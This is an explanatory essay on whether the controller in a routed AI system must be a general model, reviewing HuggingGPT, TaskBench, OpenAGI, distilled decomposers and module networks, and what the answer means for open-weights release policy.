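# Whether the controller of a routed AI system must be a general model

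## What the controller does, and why its generality matters for open release

A routed AI system uses several models to answer a request. Its controller splits the request into subtasks, picks a model for each one and combines the results. Papers also call the controller an orchestrator, a coordinator, a conductor or a planner. The models it can call make up its pool, and many of them are specialists that do one kind of task, such as translating text or outlining the objects in a picture. A general model has broad knowledge and can do many unrelated tasks, including some it wasn't trained to do.

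Whether the controller has to be a general model is partly an engineering question about cost and speed. It also affects policy on open weights, which are model parameters published for anyone to download, run and modify. A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building smarter-than-human general AI, the physicist Aguirre (2025) writes that people can remove most safety measures from an open model, and generally do. One possible compromise is a narrow-only tier, under which developers may publish the weights of narrow models but not of general ones. People could then still assemble useful assistants from open parts. If the controller has to be general, however, its weights could not be published, and the tier would lose most of its appeal.

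### How HuggingGPT works

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind that is still the clearest introduction, though its models are long out of date. The system used ChatGPT as the controller, along with other GPT models that OpenAI kept closed and offered only over a network. The specialists came from Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models, and covered 24 types of task in text, images, audio and video. The researchers wrote prompts for ChatGPT instead of retraining it.

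Work on a request starts with task planning. The prompt contains the available task types, a template and some worked examples, and ChatGPT returns a list of subtasks. Each entry gives the subtask's type, an identifying number, the numbers of any subtasks that must finish first, and the inputs. Where one subtask needs the output of another, the entry holds a placeholder, which ordinary software fills in once that output exists. ChatGPT produces the whole plan in one go, before any specialist has run.

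Model selection comes next, and ordinary software does much of it without a language model. The software discards every model of the wrong task type, ranks the rest by number of downloads and keeps the top few. ChatGPT then receives the descriptions of those models and returns the name of one, with a reason. Software also handles task execution. It runs the chosen specialist models, in parallel where no subtask depends on another, and uses a local copy of a model if there is one and a cloud copy otherwise.

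In the last stage, response generation, ChatGPT receives the request, the plan, the names of the models and their raw outputs, and writes the reply. In one published case, a user asked what animal was in a photograph and what it was doing. An image classifier returned "tiger" with a score of 0.89, while a captioning model described a striped zebra on a rock. The reply named a tiger and left out the zebra. A crude rule such as "trust the classifier" would have settled the conflict the same way, so the case is weak evidence that the controller needed any information about tigers.

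HuggingGPT was therefore mostly open, except for its controller. A user could run many of the specialist models on their own machine, but every request still went to OpenAI's servers several times to plan the tasks, choose the models and write the reply.

### A medicine label

In another published case, a user asked the system to read an image aloud, as a traveller might. The plan had two steps, converting the image to text and then the text to speech. The first step returned an invoice number, but none of this required knowing what an invoice is.

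In a different request, someone in Spain photographs a box of Sintrom, a brand of the blood thinner acenocoumarol, and asks whether it is safe to take with ibuprofen. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take blood thinners, so the answer should be no, or at least not without asking a doctor.

To handle this, a pool would need a text reader to turn the photograph into Spanish text and a translator to turn that into the user's language. It would also need an extractor to pick out the active ingredient and the strength, and an interaction checker, either a model or a database, to look up what is known about combining two ingredients. HuggingGPT's pool had readers, translators and extractors, but the extractor in its published example picks out people and organisations in news text and would probably miss acenocoumarol. None of the pool's 24 task types was an interaction check.

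The user asked about a box and never mentioned ingredients, but drug interactions depend on the active ingredient, and the same drug can have different brand names in different countries. Without this information, a controller might send "Sintrom" and "ibuprofen" straight to a checker that lists drugs by ingredient, get nothing back, and tell the user that there is no known interaction, even though every specialist worked correctly. The controller needs this information when it makes the plan, so that it includes an extraction step, and again when the empty result comes back, because an empty result for a brand name is no evidence of safety.

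The knowledge can sit outside the controller. A designer who expected photographs of medicine boxes could write the steps as fixed code: read, translate, extract, check. Or the checker could convert brand names to ingredients itself. Either way, the controller would have very little left to do and wouldn't need to know any pharmacology. Problems arise when the same user asks a question nobody wrote steps for, such as whether the box may go through customs in Japan or whether the dose on the leaflet suits a child of 20 kilograms. Much of the disagreement about controllers is over how often users make requests that designers didn't anticipate.

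### What "general" can mean

LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of key terms, finds that writers often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably. The word "general" is similarly loose, with at least four meanings that matter for controllers. An argument that switches between them will look stronger than it is.

Generality can mean broad factual knowledge, such as knowing that brands differ from ingredients, that Sintrom is a medicine, and that customs offices have rules about drugs. A large database contains many such facts but cannot use them.

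Generality can mean reasoning that transfers to new tasks. A model that is general in this sense could get a type of request absent from its training and still produce a plan that includes the missing step. Aguirre defines general-purpose AI in a similar way, as systems that do a wide range of tasks, "including many they were not explicitly trained for", and can learn new ones in use.

People also use the word to mean size, measured in parameters or training computation. Size is a proxy for what a system can do, and the better proposals are explicit about this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but they limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training.

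The European Union's AI Act also makes generality a legal category. It attaches duties to any "general-purpose AI model", which it defines by significant generality and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, and the most powerful of these models are subject to heavier duties. For example, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. This status depends partly on thresholds that regulators choose, so a model can be general in every ordinary sense and still not be subject to the heavier duties.

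Size is the meaning that people most often confuse with the others, but a small model can be general because of how it is trained. Predicting the next word in text from all kinds of sources exercises many skills, which is Aguirre's reply to people who call language models narrow because they have a single training objective. A smaller network trained on the same sort of text will be worse at most of those skills but will still have a wide range of them. Shen and colleagues also tried Alpaca and Vicuna as controllers. These are open chat models with versions of 7 and 13 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Both were general, since they would attempt nearly any request in text, but they weren't very good.

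Developers can also make a compact, narrow model by pruning the skills they don't need from a general one. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, summarises work on this "narrowing" step and suggests that developers probably can't skip the broad training if they want top performance on complex tasks. If that holds for controllers, someone might have to train a general model to get a narrow one, and readers couldn't tell from the parameter count which of the two had been published.

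Generality also comes in degrees. LessWrong's *Narrow AI*, a reference page on a discussion forum about AI and rationality, describes language models as fairly general because the domain of text is large. A narrow task can also require broad knowledge. Aguirre doesn't count self-driving cars as strongly general, but he notes in a footnote that driving reliably enough to be safe takes extensive real-world knowledge. A controller could likewise have one job but need broad knowledge to do it, which would make it hard to classify as simply narrow or general.

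### Proposals that treat narrow and general models differently

The narrow-only tier is a simplified rule. The closest real proposals mostly concern training, deployment or legal liability, and address the publication of weights only secondarily.

In his essay, Aguirre proposes making developers strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault, for harm from AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous. He would exempt, among others, "narrow" AI, which he defines as having "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations" that its developers specifically designed and trained it for. He also proposes a separate scheme of risk tiers based on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality or intelligence. Strong generality includes "performance of tasks for which the model was not deliberately and specifically trained". On open release, he asks for strong restrictions on what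 developers may publish, comparing them to those on the details of nuclear and explosive technology, but he ties these restrictions to powerful systems rather than to general ones as such.

His tiers don't clearly imply a ban on open general models. He lists GPT-4, the strongest controller in the HuggingGPT experiments, as an example of a system that is strong in generality but not in the other two properties. That puts it in the second-lowest of five tiers, which has no requirements for training and only risk-dependent ones for deployment.

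Neither the liability exemptions nor the tiers contain a rule for controllers, though the essay describes a controller without using the word. Aguirre writes that modern AI systems often have "one model providing the core cognitive capacity" and others for narrower tasks. He also favours composite systems in which no component comes close to artificial general intelligence and only the whole is both highly general and highly capable. For that idea he cites Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", a framework published by the Future of Humanity Institute in 2019, in which flexible general intelligence comes from many services, "both narrow and broad". Aguirre's glossary defines "Tool AI", the kind he wants people to build, as a combination of "human-competitive general-purpose AI, narrow AI, and guaranteed control". The best-known proposals for building safe AI from components therefore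 include a general model.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty that caps the computation in any training run, with exceptions for "safe, narrow AI activities" such as self-driving cars and possibly medical technology. The treaty's article on definitions covers seventeen terms but not "narrow"; officials would decide case by case. The definition closest to covering controllers, that of "methods used to create frontier models", excludes "methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model", such as prompting. Shen and colleagues turned ChatGPT into a controller with prompts alone, so their method would fall outside that definition. The exclusion is reasonable in a treaty about training, but it means that someone could combine existing models into a much more general assistant without a training run to which the caps would apply.

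Two campaigning documents propose limits based on general intelligence. The 2024 plan *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. One of its safety conditions, as listed by a critic who blogs as starship006 (2024), is to limit "the general intelligence of AI systems" so that they cannot become superhuman at general tasks. ControlAI, an advocacy group, wants national regulators to oversee companies whose models exceed certain compute thresholds and "general intelligence benchmarks". Neither proposal singles out the controller, but they would probably affect it differently. A limit on systems could cover an assembled assistant as a whole, whereas a benchmark for models would apply to each component separately. Every specialist in a pool might then fall well below the benchmark even if the assistant built from them exceeded it.

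### The argument in premises

The worry about the narrow-only tier goes like this.

1. An assistant made of narrow models needs a controller.
2. That controller must be a general model.
3. The narrow-only tier forbids open weights for general models.
4. So under the tier, either no assistant made of narrow models is open from end to end, or the tier makes an exception for controllers and lets open general models back in.

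Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since something has to connect the parts, but whatever connects them can be trivial. Aguirre's glossary classifies Siri and Alexa as narrow AI, and for years such voice assistants worked mainly by matching a command to one of a fixed set of functions. If that is enough to count as an assistant, premise 2 is false, so the argument is only interesting for assistants that accept requests their designers didn't list.

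Premise 3 states the rule, but the rule would not fully work in practice. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public. Similarly, a release tier could keep future general models out of the open pool, but anyone could go on using an older one as a controller. The tier would then have an effect only to the extent that better controllers make better assistants.

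The argument also needs "general" to mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3, and it easily might not. Suppose controllers need reasoning that transfers to new tasks, a model of a few billion parameters has enough of it, and the rule defines general models by training computation. Then the small controller is legal and the conclusion doesn't follow. That would also be a problem for supporters of the tier, because their rule would let general models through. Or suppose controllers need broad factual knowledge but use it only to make plans. Such a model could plausibly count as narrow under a definition like Aguirre's, which refers to a fixed and limited scope of tasks.

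If the conclusion does follow, each of its two branches has a different problem. With a hosted controller, the developer keeps the weights and users reach the model over a network. The photograph of the medicine box, or the text on it, then goes to a company that can log it, refuse to process it, or change the service next month. An exception for controllers has a worse problem. ChatGPT was a controller in HuggingGPT only because of its prompt, and anyone who downloaded the weights of a model like that could use it as a general model by deleting the prompt. The exception is safe only if a controller can be good at controlling and bad at everything else, which would mean premise 2 is false.

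Premise 2 is therefore the one to test, and it is an empirical claim. Shen and colleagues conclude from their results that the controller must be a powerful language model, because Alpaca and Vicuna did much worse than GPT-3.5. But all three are general models, so the comparison shows only that a better general model controls better, which is a weaker claim than premise 2. The experiment did not include a model trained only to control.

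A swap test of premise 2 would keep the pool fixed, replace the general controller with a narrow one or with ordinary code, and measure what gets worse. If a narrow controller does as well on requests its designers never anticipated, the premise fails. The result could easily differ from one of the controller's jobs to another. HuggingGPT, for example, used a filter and a download count for most of model selection but left all of the planning to ChatGPT.

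## Breaking a request into subtasks

The controller first outputs a plan, which in HuggingGPT is a list of subtasks with their dependencies and inputs. A plan can be a single subtask, a chain in which each step uses the previous step's result, or a branching graph in which a later step uses several earlier results.

Suppose the pool for the Sintrom request has an interaction checker that lists drugs by active ingredient. A correct plan and a faulty one might look like this:

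| Plan | Step | Subtask | Waits for | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | Read all the text on the box | nothing | the photograph |
| Correct | 2 | Translate it | step 1 | output of step 1 |
| Correct | 3 | Extract the active ingredient and strength | step 2 | output of step 2 |
| Correct | 4 | Check for interactions | step 3 | output of step 3, "ibuprofen" |
| Faulty | 1 | Read the name on the box | nothing | the photograph |
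| Faulty | 2 | Check for interactions | step 1 | output of step 1, "ibuprofen" |

The faulty plan is a plausible shortcut, and its form is valid because the checker takes text as input and the plan gives it text. Software can reject a plan that sends a photograph to the translator, or one in which two steps depend on each other, but it would run this plan and look up "Sintrom" in a list of ingredients.

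### Distilling decomposition and solving separately

*Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a small model can take over decomposition from a large one. It splits question answering into two stages, in which one model writes subquestions and a second model answers them and then the original question. The experiment replaces the model at each stage in turn with a smaller one.

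The method was distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher was GPT-3.5, and the students were Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B, open models with 13 and 7 billion parameters. All three are now old, but the comparison between the two stages is still useful because it used the same students for both.

To train a decomposer, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to write up to three helpful subquestions for each question without answering them, then trained the student model to produce the same subquestions. For datasets with known answers, they also made a version of the training data that kept only the subquestions that had led GPT-3.5 to the right answer. They trained a solver on GPT-3.5's answers to the subquestions and the main question.

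The experiments used three datasets. GSM8K contains math word problems. DROP contains questions about passages of text, many of which require counting or arithmetic. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, each combining two simpler ones. The scores below are out of 100, and "GPT" means GPT-3.5.

| Decomposer | Solver | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT | 20.3 | 46.5 | 49.6 |
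| GPT | GPT | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Untrained Vicuna | GPT | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Distilled Vicuna | GPT | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| Distilled Vicuna, screened | GPT | 67.8 | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| GPT | Untrained Vicuna | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT | Distilled Vicuna | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

("Untrained" here means without the extra training on GPT-3.5's outputs. Vicuna was already a general chat model.)

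With GPT-3.5 as the solver, replacing the GPT decomposer with untrained Vicuna lowered scores by 2 points on GSM8K and almost 9 on DROP. Distilling the GPT decomposer into Vicuna recovered nearly all of the loss on DROP and slightly outperformed the GPT decomposer on GSM8K, at less than a tenth of its cost by the researchers' estimate. Distilling the solver worked much worse, lowering the GSM8K score from 65.1 to 49.0 and leaving the DROP score below that of untrained Vicuna.

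Wu and colleagues tested Mistral only on Bamboogle. It scored 56.8 as a decomposer for GPT-3.5 before training, 55.2 after distillation and 60.0 with screening. It scored 40.8 as a distilled solver. Each question is worth 0.8 points, so the decomposers' scores differ by only a few questions, but the solver's score is clearly lower.

The DROP result is weaker evidence than it appears that solving is harder to distil. Wu and colleagues noticed that distilled solvers sometimes gave the answer to a subquestion as their final answer. When they trained the solver to give only the final answer, its DROP score rose from 13.4 to 53.2, close to GPT-3.5's 55.7. When they trained it on the dataset's true answers, it scored 72.6 with a decomposer and 72.3 without one. So on DROP a small model could learn to solve too, and decomposition added almost nothing. The same change to the training ruined the solver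 on GSM8K, where it scored 5.5. The claim therefore rests mostly on the mathematics results and on 125 questions from Bamboogle.

#### Transfer to a different kind of question

A useful decomposer has to handle requests unlike those in its training data. Wu and colleagues trained the screened decomposer on one dataset and tested it on another, keeping GPT-3.5 as the solver. The decomposer trained on GSM8K scored 51.1 on DROP, compared with 55.7 for the GPT decomposer. The one trained on DROP scored 63.2 on GSM8K, compared with 65.1 for the GPT decomposer. Solvers transferred much worse, scoring 8.0 on DROP and 11.3 on GSM8K.

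The researchers conclude that distilled decomposition generalises well, but most of the apparent transfer is ability that Vicuna already had from its general training. Before the decomposition training, Vicuna scored 47.1 on DROP and 62.9 on GSM8K. Training on DROP improved the GSM8K score by only 0.3 points, and training on GSM8K produced about a third of the improvement on DROP that training on DROP itself did. The result shows that narrow training did little damage to decomposition on the other dataset, but it doesn't show that a decomposer without a general model underneath would transfer.

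The setup also reduced the effect of poor subquestions, because the solver received the original question and any accompanying passage along with them. For a DROP question about how many field goals two teams kicked in the first half, untrained Vicuna's subquestions were about which teams had played and who was ahead at the end. A capable solver can ignore those and work from the passage. On a subset of GSM8K, GPT-4 as the solver scored 90.5 with GPT-3.5's subquestions and 88.5 with untrained Vicuna's. In a routed system, a specialist usually receives only the input that the plan gives it, so an interaction checker that receives "Sintrom" can't refer back to the original question.

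#### Easy to distil, hard to acquire

Wu and colleagues offer a hypothesis, which they did not test, for why a small model can learn decomposition from a few thousand examples when it hadn't learned it from its original training. They suggest that the skill is "easy to distill but difficult to acquire". On their view, large models acquire it by training on huge amounts of data, but a small model can then learn it from a few demonstrations because the skill is abstract and doesn't involve many facts. They compare this to learning a physics theorem in class, which is much easier than discovering it from observations.

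If they are right, a narrow decomposer still needs a general teacher, and in this experiment it also needed a general student. The narrow-only tier restricts what developers publish, not what they train, so a company could keep the teacher private and release the student. Open developers would then depend on whoever had a good teacher, but users could still run the whole assistant on their own machines.

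An exception for controllers would require the student to count as narrow, and there is some evidence that it does. When Wu and colleagues used the screened Vicuna decomposer as a solver, it scored 6.0 on GSM8K and 7.9 on DROP, compared with 28.4 and 26.6 for untrained Vicuna on the same subquestions. However, the training may have changed how the model responds without removing much of what it had learned. A few hours of training on ordinary question answering might well restore the lost ability, and anyone with the weights could try. Wu and colleagues did not test this.

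### Planning for a pool of specialists

In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, every subquestion went to the same solver, so the decomposer never had to plan for models with different abilities. Shen and colleagues scored this kind of planning directly in their HuggingGPT experiments. They collected requests from annotators, had GPT-4 write the reference plans, and compared GPT-3.5, Vicuna-7B and Alpaca-7B as controllers.

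| Controller | One subtask: accuracy | Chain: F1 | Branching graph: share GPT-4 judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.5 | 22.8 | 13.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 23.9 | 22.9 | 19.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.6 | 51.9 | 50.5 |

F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a plan omits a subtask or includes one that doesn't belong. GPT-3.5 was far ahead on all three kinds of request. GPT-4's reference plans could have favoured a model from the same developer, but Shen and colleagues also had experts write plans for 46 complex requests. Against these, the models ranked in the same order but scored lower. GPT-4 got 41% of the chains right, GPT-3.5 got 18%, Vicuna got 7% and Alpaca got none.

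These scores cover only the types of subtask in a plan, not their inputs. If a plan for the Sintrom request had all four correct steps but the instruction in step 3 was to extract the brand name, it would get full marks and still fail.

Some of the gap also comes from how familiar each model was with the required format. When the worked examples in the prompt covered ten task types instead of two, GPT-3.5's accuracy on single subtasks rose from 43% to 53%, while GPT-4's rose only from 66% to 68%. Nobody had trained Vicuna or Alpaca to write such plans, and *Divide-or-Conquer?* suggests that such training helps small models a lot.

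Poor planning was also only part of why the small controllers failed. In a separate evaluation with 130 requests, human judges found 58% of Vicuna-13B's plans reasonable, compared with 78% of GPT-3.5's. But the whole system resolved only 16% of the requests with Vicuna, compared with 63% with GPT-3.5. Much of that gap must have come from steps after planning, or from details of the plans that the judges overlooked.

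#### TaskBench

The HuggingGPT group later built *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), a larger benchmark that scores the parts of a plan separately. They started with three pools of tools, one containing 23 types of Hugging Face model. They drew a graph of which tools could follow which, picked a small piece of it, and had GPT-4 write a user request that the piece would satisfy. That piece then served as the reference plan.

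The table gives results for the Hugging Face pool. The first column measures how many words a model's step descriptions share with the reference descriptions. The other two are F1 scores, one for choosing the right tools and one for connecting them correctly.

| Model | Step descriptions | Tools | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52.4 | 81.5 | 54.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.0 | 69.5 | 33.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.0 | 66.0 | 21.9 |
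| CodeLlama-13B | 38.8 | 53.2 | 14.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | 37.1 | 50.8 | 7.3 |

Mistral-7B described the steps almost as well as GPT-3.5 and chose nearly as many of the right tools, but it was clearly worse at connecting them. Vicuna named about half of the tools and connected almost none. For these models, working out which step needs which result was harder than listing the steps. The absolute scores are out of date and don't establish limits on small models in general.

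The gap also depended on the pool. On a pool of everyday services such as shopping and travel booking, CodeLlama-13B slightly beat GPT-3.5 at connecting tools, scoring 63.2 to 60.7. Shen and colleagues think its training on code helped, since code is also structured text. On the same pool, adding two worked examples to the prompt raised CodeLlama's score for choosing tools from 71.6 to 92.3.

Longer plans were harder even for GPT-4. It got the entire graph right for 96% of requests that needed one tool, 54% of those that needed four (the number of steps in the correct Sintrom plan), and 25% of those that needed eight. This measure is strict because a plan can differ from the reference and still work, and some of the references were wrong. The researchers' labelling team found errors in 18 of the 148 samples it checked. One flawed reference plan analysed the sentiment of foreign-language articles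 before translating them into English.

TaskBench is limited as evidence on the question of generality mainly because GPT-4 wrote each request to fit the pool, and many of the requests more or less spell out the plan. In one example, the user asks to download an audio file, reduce its background noise, add reverb and combine it with another file. GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama both omitted the download, a failure to follow the text that had nothing to do with knowledge of audio.

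The graph would also have accepted the faulty Sintrom plan. In the Hugging Face pool, two tools can connect if one produces the type of data that the other accepts. A text reader produces text and an interaction checker accepts it, so the two can connect. A better graph would have separate types for brand names and ingredients, but the pharmacological knowledge would then come from whoever designed the graph.

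#### OpenAGI

Ge, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAGI*, scored the specialists' final output instead of the controller's plan. Their benchmark has 185 multi-step tasks, such as repairing a noisy, blurred photograph and then answering a question about it in German. They compared large closed models with small open ones, which they trained in two ways. The first used human-written example plans. The second, reinforcement learning from task feedback, ran each plan and rewarded the controller based on the quality of the result.

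After both kinds of training, LLaMA-2-13B scored 0.374 overall, almost the same as GPT-3.5 with worked examples in its prompt (0.377). GPT-4 with examples scored 0.528. Flan-T5-Large, with only 770 million parameters, rose from 0 to 0.254, slightly above GPT-4 without examples.

Performance varied widely by task type, which the overall scores don't show. On tasks that end in an image, the trained LLaMA scored 0.758, better than GPT-4's 0.648. On tasks that end in text, it scored 0.240 to GPT-4's 0.631. Flan-T5 earned nearly all of its points on image tasks. These tasks often involve undoing damage that the researchers had added, such as blur, noise or missing colour, so a small set of repair sequences can solve many of them. A small controller seems to have learned these sequences well without becoming good at the other tasks.

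The comparison has a few problems. Ge and colleagues used only about 18 tasks for training and another 18 for testing, each a tenth of the total. They restricted the small models' output during reinforcement learning to make unworkable plans less likely. They also used GPT-3.5 to convert every controller's text into a list of specialists, so a general model still did part of the controller's job. That part is fairly mechanical, and ordinary software could probably do it if the controller wrote in a fixed format.

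### Decomposers built for a fixed pool

All of these controllers started out as general language models. Earlier researchers built routed systems without such models, and their work shows what a much narrower decomposer can do.

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that answers questions about pictures with a small set of neural modules. One kind of module finds an object, for example, and another names a property such as colour. The controller is a standard grammar parser followed by fixed rules. For "what color is the truck?", the parser's output reduces to color(truck). The rules turn the inner term, "truck", into a module that finds the truck, and the outer term, "color", into a module that names its colour. For a yes/no question, the final module instead checks whether anything is there.

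This controller used only grammar, with no information about trucks, and it could build combinations of modules that had never occurred in training. However, its output left out some of the information in the question. It turned both "what is flying?" and "what are flying?" into what(fly), although the answers should be "kite" and "kites". Andreas and colleagues added a separate network that read the whole question and could correct for this. That network also supplied some common sense, such as a guess that a bear in an unclear picture is brown.

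The parser did badly on longer questions. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) reports that on CLEVR, a dataset of questions about simple shapes, the parser failed for many questions and fell back on a default plan, roughly "what thing", which ignored the question's structure. Even when it didn't fail, it often missed something essential. For example, its output for "What material is the big purple cylinder?" didn't mention the cylinder.

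Later systems replaced the fixed rules with learned ones. *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016) describes how to learn the choice of plan together with the modules, without labels for the correct plans. In *Learning to Reason* (2017), Hu, Andreas and colleagues dropped the parser, which they called brittle, and trained a network to predict the plan directly. On CLEVR, their system made nearly 50% fewer errors than the best earlier attention-based systems. So a decomposer that is narrow by almost any definition can work well, at least when the questions concern a closed world of shapes and a fixed set of operations.

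#### Learning which questions the pool can answer

Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020), in *Text Modular Networks*, trained a decomposer to fit existing models. Their system, ModularQA, had two models to choose from: a question-answering model that picks a short answer out of a passage, and a calculator that could subtract, compare, and take a percentage away from 100. The decomposer was BART-Large, a pretrained language model that is very small by current standards.

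The researchers trained the decomposer in three steps, without needing people to write decompositions. First, they trained a model to take a passage, an answer and some suggested words, and write the sort of question that the passage reader could answer. Next, they took complex questions with known final answers and searched for intermediate answers that could lead there. For instance, if the final answer was 1 year, 2002 and 2003 in the passage were candidates. They generated subquestions for those intermediate answers and threw out any that the passage reader got wrong. Finally, they trained the decomposer on the resulting sequences.

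One ModularQA example is the question of how many years it took for the services sector to rebound. The system generates a subquestion about the year the sector rebounded (2003), then one about the year it started "to take a dip" (2002), and subtracts. The original question doesn't mention a dip, so the decomposer had to supply the idea that a rebound follows a fall. Its only inputs were the question and the earlier subquestions with their answers. This is a small example of a narrowly trained decomposer adding a step that the user left out, as the Sintrom plan also requires.

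ModularQA generates several possible subquestions, sends them to the pool, and keeps the sequence with the best score. On DROP questions within its scope, it scored 87.9, close to the 91.6 of a specialised system that gave no explanations. When it was limited to the most likely subquestion at each step, it scored 60.2, so trying alternatives on the pool made up for much of the decomposer's weakness.

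The system's scope is narrow, though. Khot and colleagues wrote rules for recognising five types of question, and only 18.7% of the DROP training questions matched them. They left out counting questions, such as how many touchdowns a player scored, because the passage reader can return only one answer at a time. They also left out questions such as whether two people are both musicians, because it couldn't answer yes or no.

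The researchers also tested ModularQA on all of HotpotQA, another dataset of multi-step questions, without such a filter. It scored 61.8, against 75.5 for a specialised system. Of its errors, 65% came from questions with an intermediate step that had several answers or a yes/no answer. The decomposer had no suitable subquestion for these steps. A more general decomposer would have had the same trouble with this pool, because the passage reader lacked the needed ability. To extend the system, somebody has to notice a new type of question, add a model to the pool, and then write new rules to generate training examples for that model.

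### Whether language understanding is enough

Wu and colleagues argue that decomposition depends mainly on understanding the text. Their example is "who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?", which becomes "how old is Messi?", "how old is Ronaldo?" and "who is older?". Writing these subquestions doesn't require the facts about football players that are needed to answer them.

The example supports their claim because the names make no difference to the plan. Replace Messi and Ronaldo with any two invented names and the subquestions keep the same form. The planner has to understand that "older" compares ages, which is part of knowing English. (There are two famous footballers called Ronaldo, so a careful planner might add a step to find out which one the user means. That would take a fact.)

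The medicine request shows that breaking a request into subtasks sometimes depends on facts, so the general claim that it doesn't is too strong. The questions "is Sintrom safe to take with ibuprofen?" and "is acenocoumarol safe to take with ibuprofen?" have the same grammar, but only the first needs a step that converts a brand to an ingredient. The planner can't identify that difference from the wording alone. Planning is harder still when the request includes a photograph. HuggingGPT's controller writes the whole plan before any specialist model has processed the picture, so "is this safe to take with ibuprofen?" could be about a medicine, a vitamin or a bottle of wine.

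The controller doesn't necessarily have to store those facts. The specialists' descriptions could specify that the interaction checker accepts only active ingredients and that the extractor returns them. A planner could then work out the right order with very little knowledge of pharmacology, but it would have to be good at using descriptions. When Ge and colleagues added detailed descriptions of the specialists to prompts without worked examples, GPT-4's score rose from 0.238 to 0.372, while LLaMA-2-13B's fell from 0.153 to 0.057. The extra text seems to have confused the smaller model, which had not yet been trained for the task.

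The controller could also look facts up. In another OpenAGI example, the user asks for a traditional Chinese painting on the theme "Gao Shan Liu Shui", or "High Mountain and Flowing Water". GPT-3.5's plan began with web searches about the theme and the style, then used the results to write instructions for the image generator. A controller could do the same with "Sintrom". It would need to recognise that the word is unfamiliar and that its meaning could change the plan, which is much less demanding than knowing thousands of brands. A cautious designer could make the search a fixed first step for every unfamiliar name.

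The knowledge could instead come from training, as knowledge of the dip did in ModularQA. A few hundred examples of medicine requests would probably be enough to teach a small decomposer to extract the ingredient every time. But such training covers only the kinds of request that somebody thought to include, and the decomposer might still fail on requests that involve customs rules.

The published tests leave this last point mostly open. Wu and colleagues tested only mathematics and question answering, and they list tool use and multi-step agents as future work. A better swap test would compare a narrow decomposer with a general one on pairs of requests that are worded alike but need different plans, such as the two about Sintrom and acenocoumarol. Neither controller could get both plans right from grammar alone.

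## Choosing a model for each subtask

Once a plan contains a subtask such as "extract the active ingredient and strength", the controller has to send it to one of the models in the pool. This job is narrower than planning because the controller chooses from a fixed list. Selection is therefore a classification problem, in which the controller scores each model for the subtask and picks the one with the highest score.

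Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, give a formal version. For a request *q* and a model *m*, the selector estimates *p(m, q)*, the probability that *m* will answer *q* correctly. It then picks the model with the highest estimate or, if cost matters, the one with the highest value of

(1 − λ) · *p(m, q)* − λ · *c(m, q)*

Here *c* is the cost of the call as a fraction of the most expensive model's cost, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much cost matters. Suppose a large extractor has a 90% chance of success and a cost of 1, while a small one has an 80% chance and a cost of 0.2. The large extractor scores higher when λ is 0, but when λ is 0.2, it scores 0.52 and the small one scores 0.60.

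Most research on model selection tests how to assign whole questions to general language models, not how to assign subtasks to specialists. General models have overlapping abilities, so a poor choice often still produces a correct answer. A poor choice of specialist can fail completely, because a translation model can't extract an ingredient. But specialists should also be easier to tell apart. For example, HuggingGPT's software could rule out most of its pool by task type alone.

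### Lookups and small classifiers

The simplest learned selector is a nearest-neighbour lookup, or kNN. A developer runs every model in the pool on a few thousand sample requests and records which ones each model answers correctly. A network called an encoder then turns each sample into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. For each new request, the selector finds the most similar samples, called neighbours, and picks the model that did best on them. *RouterBench* (2024) reports that using 40 neighbours worked better than using 5 or 10.

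For the ingredient subtask, the 40 nearest samples might be other requests to extract substances from labels. If a chemical extractor succeeded on 35 of them and a people-and-organisations extractor on 4, the selector picks the chemical extractor. It can do this without facts about drugs, as long as its encoder places requests about labels near each other.

A small classifier replaces the lookup with a trained network. The best one in *RouterBench* took the encoder's output as input and had just two hidden layers of 100 units each.

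In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) built selectors of several sizes for a simpler choice, between one strong, expensive model and one weak, cheap model. They trained the selectors on people's preferences between pairs of answers. According to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), the data consisted of 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous models' answers, and 120,000 synthetic examples. The largest selector was Llama 3 8B, a general language model, which took eight high-end GPUs to train. A much smaller one was trained on a single GPU with 8 GB of memory. It used matrix factorisation, a technique from film and shopping recommendations, which learns a list of numbers for each model and scores the model by how well its list matches the request's list.

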